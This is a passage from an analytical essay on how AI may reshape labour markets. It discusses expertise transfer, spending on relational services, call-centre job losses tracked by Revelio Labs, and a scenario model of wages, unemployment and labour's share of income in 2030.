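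Little of what has happened since 2024 resembles the proposal. AI helped inexperienced customer-support agents most, which shows that it can pass on some expertise. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that firms that adopted AI were moving senior tasks into junior job advertisements. In Utah's acne pilot, AI writes prescriptions under a physician's supervision, which is closer to replacing the less qualified professional than to promoting her.

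Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, accepts that AI could quickly give novices expert abilities, but he expects inequality to widen because, he says, the people adopting it are mainly highly paid and highly skilled (Zhao 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn). Adoption patterns can change as AI spreads, so this is weak evidence about the long run. Still, it suggests that the redistribution of expertise Autor hopes for won't happen just because the tools are available.

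AI has created some work for experts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance to train and evaluate AI. The pay premium averages about 15% to 25%, but it is close to zero for routine tasks and reaches 35% to 50% for people with scarce credentials who do the hardest ones. So this work mostly rewards people whose expertise was already scarce, and it helps AI developers automate more of what those people do.

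IKEA is a more encouraging example. As its chatbot took over their old tasks, the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. The service brought in about €1.3 billion, or around €150,000 per retrained worker, although much of that presumably came from furniture sales. Wong doesn't report what happened to the workers' wages, so it isn't clear that these were better jobs, but the company did find these workers new office work.

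### Spending more on people

Wong attributes the IKEA workers' success to what he calls first-personal experience, such as sensing what a customer wants while planning a room together. He argues that AI can't learn this from text, however cheap computing becomes. Imas's argument is economic and doesn't depend on AI having limits. He expects people to spend more on the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them, because AI will make everything else cheaper.

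Suppose a household spends $80,000 a year on things that machines can make and $20,000 on tutoring, restaurant meals and other services where it values dealing with a person. AI then halves the price of the machine-made things. The household can buy everything it bought before for $60,000, which leaves $40,000. If it spends half of that on more machine-made things and half on services, its spending on services doubles.

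Economists call this an income effect, because the household behaves as if it had become richer. Similarly, when farming became more productive, people ate more but spent a smaller share of their budgets on food, and the difference went to manufactured goods and later to services. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter.

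This is good evidence that richer people want more services, but weaker evidence that they want people to provide them, because for most of the period no machine could teach a class or nurse a patient. A family that hired a tutor in 1990 may have wanted a human teacher or just better grades.

Imas's spending data also don't separate what people pay for human attention from what they pay for the rest of a service. In 2022 the highest-earning fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. But private school fees pay for small classes and access to good universities as well as a teacher's attention. Imas also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, though some of those workers, such as kitchen porters and billing clerks, never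 meet a customer.

He acknowledged in the debate that nobody has the data to identify relational jobs. Researchers would have to ask customers how much they would pay for a fully automated service, and how much they would pay for the same service with one task left to a person. If patients would pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support them, the doctor's job would be relational even if machines did everything else.

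Counting the social skills an occupation requires isn't an adequate way to identify where displaced workers could go. Wong built an index of relational content from ratings of how important skills such as negotiation and helping customers are in each occupation. Paralegals score low, while customer-service representatives score high, along with nurses and teachers. Yet IKEA's chatbot took over almost half of its representatives' inquiries. A good representative needs patience and tact, but many callers only want a refund, which requires little of either.

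Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it won't approach zero and that the relational sector will employ many people. He limits the argument mainly to rich countries, since countries that produce commodities for export may not have enough domestic spending to support new service jobs.

### New machine-made things to want

The economist Philip Trammell objects that Imas assumes a fixed list of things to buy. In the debate, he imagined an economist in Mongolia in 1400 who foresees great advances in automation and concludes that people will soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. But inventors kept coming up with other things to buy, and the share of income that people spend on singers remained tiny.

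In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that today's billionaires are a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend if they become as rich, because by then machines will be making new goods that billionaires can't yet buy. Rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. Average incomes are now hundreds of times higher, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero.

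Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because his relational sector also includes doctors, teachers and carers. This is fair, since people spend much more on health care and education than on singers. But those services grew while machines couldn't supply them, so their past growth doesn't show whether patients and students will still choose human providers once machines are an alternative.

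Imas concedes that labour's share could fall to zero if new machine-made goods multiply fast enough and new human services don't. Trammell says it could go either way. More machine output doesn't necessarily mean more spending on machines. Patel points out that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to research by the economist Chad Jones. The price of transistors fell faster than people found uses for more of them. But the cost of renting one of NVIDIA's H100 chips has recently risen above its level of three years ago, because better models have made computing more useful.

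Trammell's objection is strongest over many decades. A translator who loses her job this year needs to know what customers will buy over the next ten or twenty years, when nursing and teaching could still grow. AI may make the objection matter sooner by speeding up the invention of new products, an effect that Imas's formal model leaves out.

### How many people the human end can support

Workers whose pay falls as fast as their cost of living can't help fund a boom in human services. The household in the earlier example became richer because its income stayed at $100,000 while prices fell. If AI had also cut its income to $60,000, it could have bought only what it bought before, and its spending on services would have stayed at $20,000.

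McGurk and Khachaturov expect rich buyers and institutions, rather than mid-tier households, to pay for most premium human work. They warn that such work may support few livelihoods.

A rough calculation shows why spending by AI's owners might create few jobs. Suppose AI makes its owners $500 billion a year richer, and they spend a tenth of that on human work at $100,000 per worker. That would support 500,000 jobs, whereas roughly 100 million Americans work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The newly employed would also buy human services, but they would spend most of their pay on housing and machine-made goods. If everyone who receives the money spends a fifth of it on further human work, the total rises to only 625,000 jobs.

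This leaves out services that ordinary households, insurers and governments pay for, which make up most of Imas's 50 million jobs. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because McGurk and Khachaturov discuss work that earns a premium, while Imas counts any work where a person's involvement adds value. A home carer can work in the relational sector for very low pay, and her wages may not rise much if thousands of displaced office workers apply for the same jobs.

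Nursing and teaching come closer to replacing the lost mid-level jobs, since they are skilled jobs with middling pay. But both usually require qualifications that take years to earn, so an unemployed paralegal can't become a nurse within months, however strong the demand for nurses. Public budgets also largely determine how many teachers there are.

### Where call-centre workers went

Call centres offer early evidence on what happens to people who leave an exposed job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising year on year in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

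Revelio Labs also examined middle-income countries, where call centres had been a common route into office work. Before ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment there grew in step with other office and administrative jobs. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. The timing suggests that AI has contributed, though there may be other causes.

Good jobs were therefore still available in these countries, but few call-centre workers got them. Only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer-service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Some would have changed jobs anyway, so the figures don't isolate the effect of losing a job to AI. They may also understate how many did badly,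 because Revelio relies on online professional profiles, which people who become drivers or stop working have little reason to update.

The Philippines appears to contradict the global decline. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry is still expanding and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That total includes information technology and other business services, so it can grow even if call centres don't. Work may also be moving there from richer countries. Emma Harrington, an economist, told Fortune that tools that lower language barriers also make it easier to trade labour between countries. A customer-service agent in Ohio could then lose her job to a worker in Manila who uses AI, without any change in the global headcount.

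Most of the moves that Revelio could track were into other office jobs, which AI may also affect. If those jobs shrink too, more people will look for manual and in-person work, as many less-educated routine workers did in the United States between 1980 and 2005. Suppose a city has 1,000 home carers, and 100 former office workers want to join them. If agencies hire 0.5% more carers for each 1% fall in pay, pay has to fall by about 17% for all the newcomers to find work. If agencies hire 2% more for each 1% fall, pay has to fall by only about 5%. If the city's demand for care also grows by a tenth, pay doesn't have to fall.

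### How the speed of automation changes the outcome

Whether displaced workers push down pay in other jobs depends on how quickly they move into those jobs and how much richer AI makes the economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper, models both and compares three scenarios for the United States in 2030, without estimating how likely each one is.

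The model divides occupations into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers and are exposed to AI. Other occupations, such as construction, cleaning and driving, are not exposed. Displaced cognitive workers can look for jobs in either group but have more trouble finding one in the second.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
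|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Pay outside cognitive work rises in every scenario, and most when automation is fastest. A richer economy needs more building, repair and cleaning, and robots can't do any of this work in the model. Displaced office workers also move into these jobs too slowly to meet the demand, so in the extreme scenario electricians become scarce while nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed.

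The size of each loss depends on how quickly employers adjust wages. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust immediately, they end up 42% lower than without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers stays at 2.6%. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up 3% higher, and unemployment reaches 24%. More people then compete for other work, where pay rises by 21% instead of 34%. The case with immediate adjustment resembles the barbell account's prediction that workers keep their jobs but lose their scarcity rent.

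The model understates how much people lose by changing jobs, because it assumes that both groups start on the same wage and that anyone who moves earns the full going rate. Suppose that without AI, a paralegal would have earned $60,000 in 2030 and a warehouse worker $38,000. In the extreme scenario, the warehouse job pays about $51,000, so the paralegal would still lose 15% of her pay by taking it. In the substantial scenario, it pays about $40,000, so she would lose a third. Fewer people have to move in the substantial scenario, but those who do can lose more. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers typically lose 10% to 20% of their pay when they find new jobs, and that those who change occupation lose the most.

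The scenarios also can't test whether people could move into nursing or teaching, because the model groups registered nurses and schoolteachers with office clerks and paralegals as exposed workers. Everyone in that group earns the same wage, so the model can't show a trough in the middle either.

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of an economy about a third larger than it would have been without AI, instead of 60% of the smaller one. Their total income is therefore almost unchanged, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. But the combined pay of cognitive workers is 31% lower, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Owners of capital receive almost all of the increase in GDP.

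Because the economy gains nearly three times what cognitive workers lose, the government could in principle compensate them in full. This would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has compensated people for technological change on anything like that scale.

The three scenarios don't isolate the effect of speed, because the faster ones also assume that AI replaces workers more often and creates fewer new tasks. In another version, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's pace with the extreme scenario's disruption to workers, and assume that the supply of capital responds slowly. GDP rises by 7.2%, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gains, compared with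 a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

Trammell thinks widespread job losses could occur alongside slow growth, but that this is unlikely, because technology that can replace so many people should also make the economy much richer. For both to happen, AI would have to cost only slightly less than the people it replaces. This may be true of some expensive work at the edge of what current models can do, though the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall.

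Imas is more worried about slow displacement than sudden displacement. Telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic exchanges gradually, between about 1920 and 1940, and he says most found other work but earned less and were often underemployed. He argues that a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and that governments showed during the pandemic how quickly they can send people money. If paralegals and translators move into worse jobs a few thousand at a time, the unemployment rate may hardly change, and governments will be under less pressure to help them.
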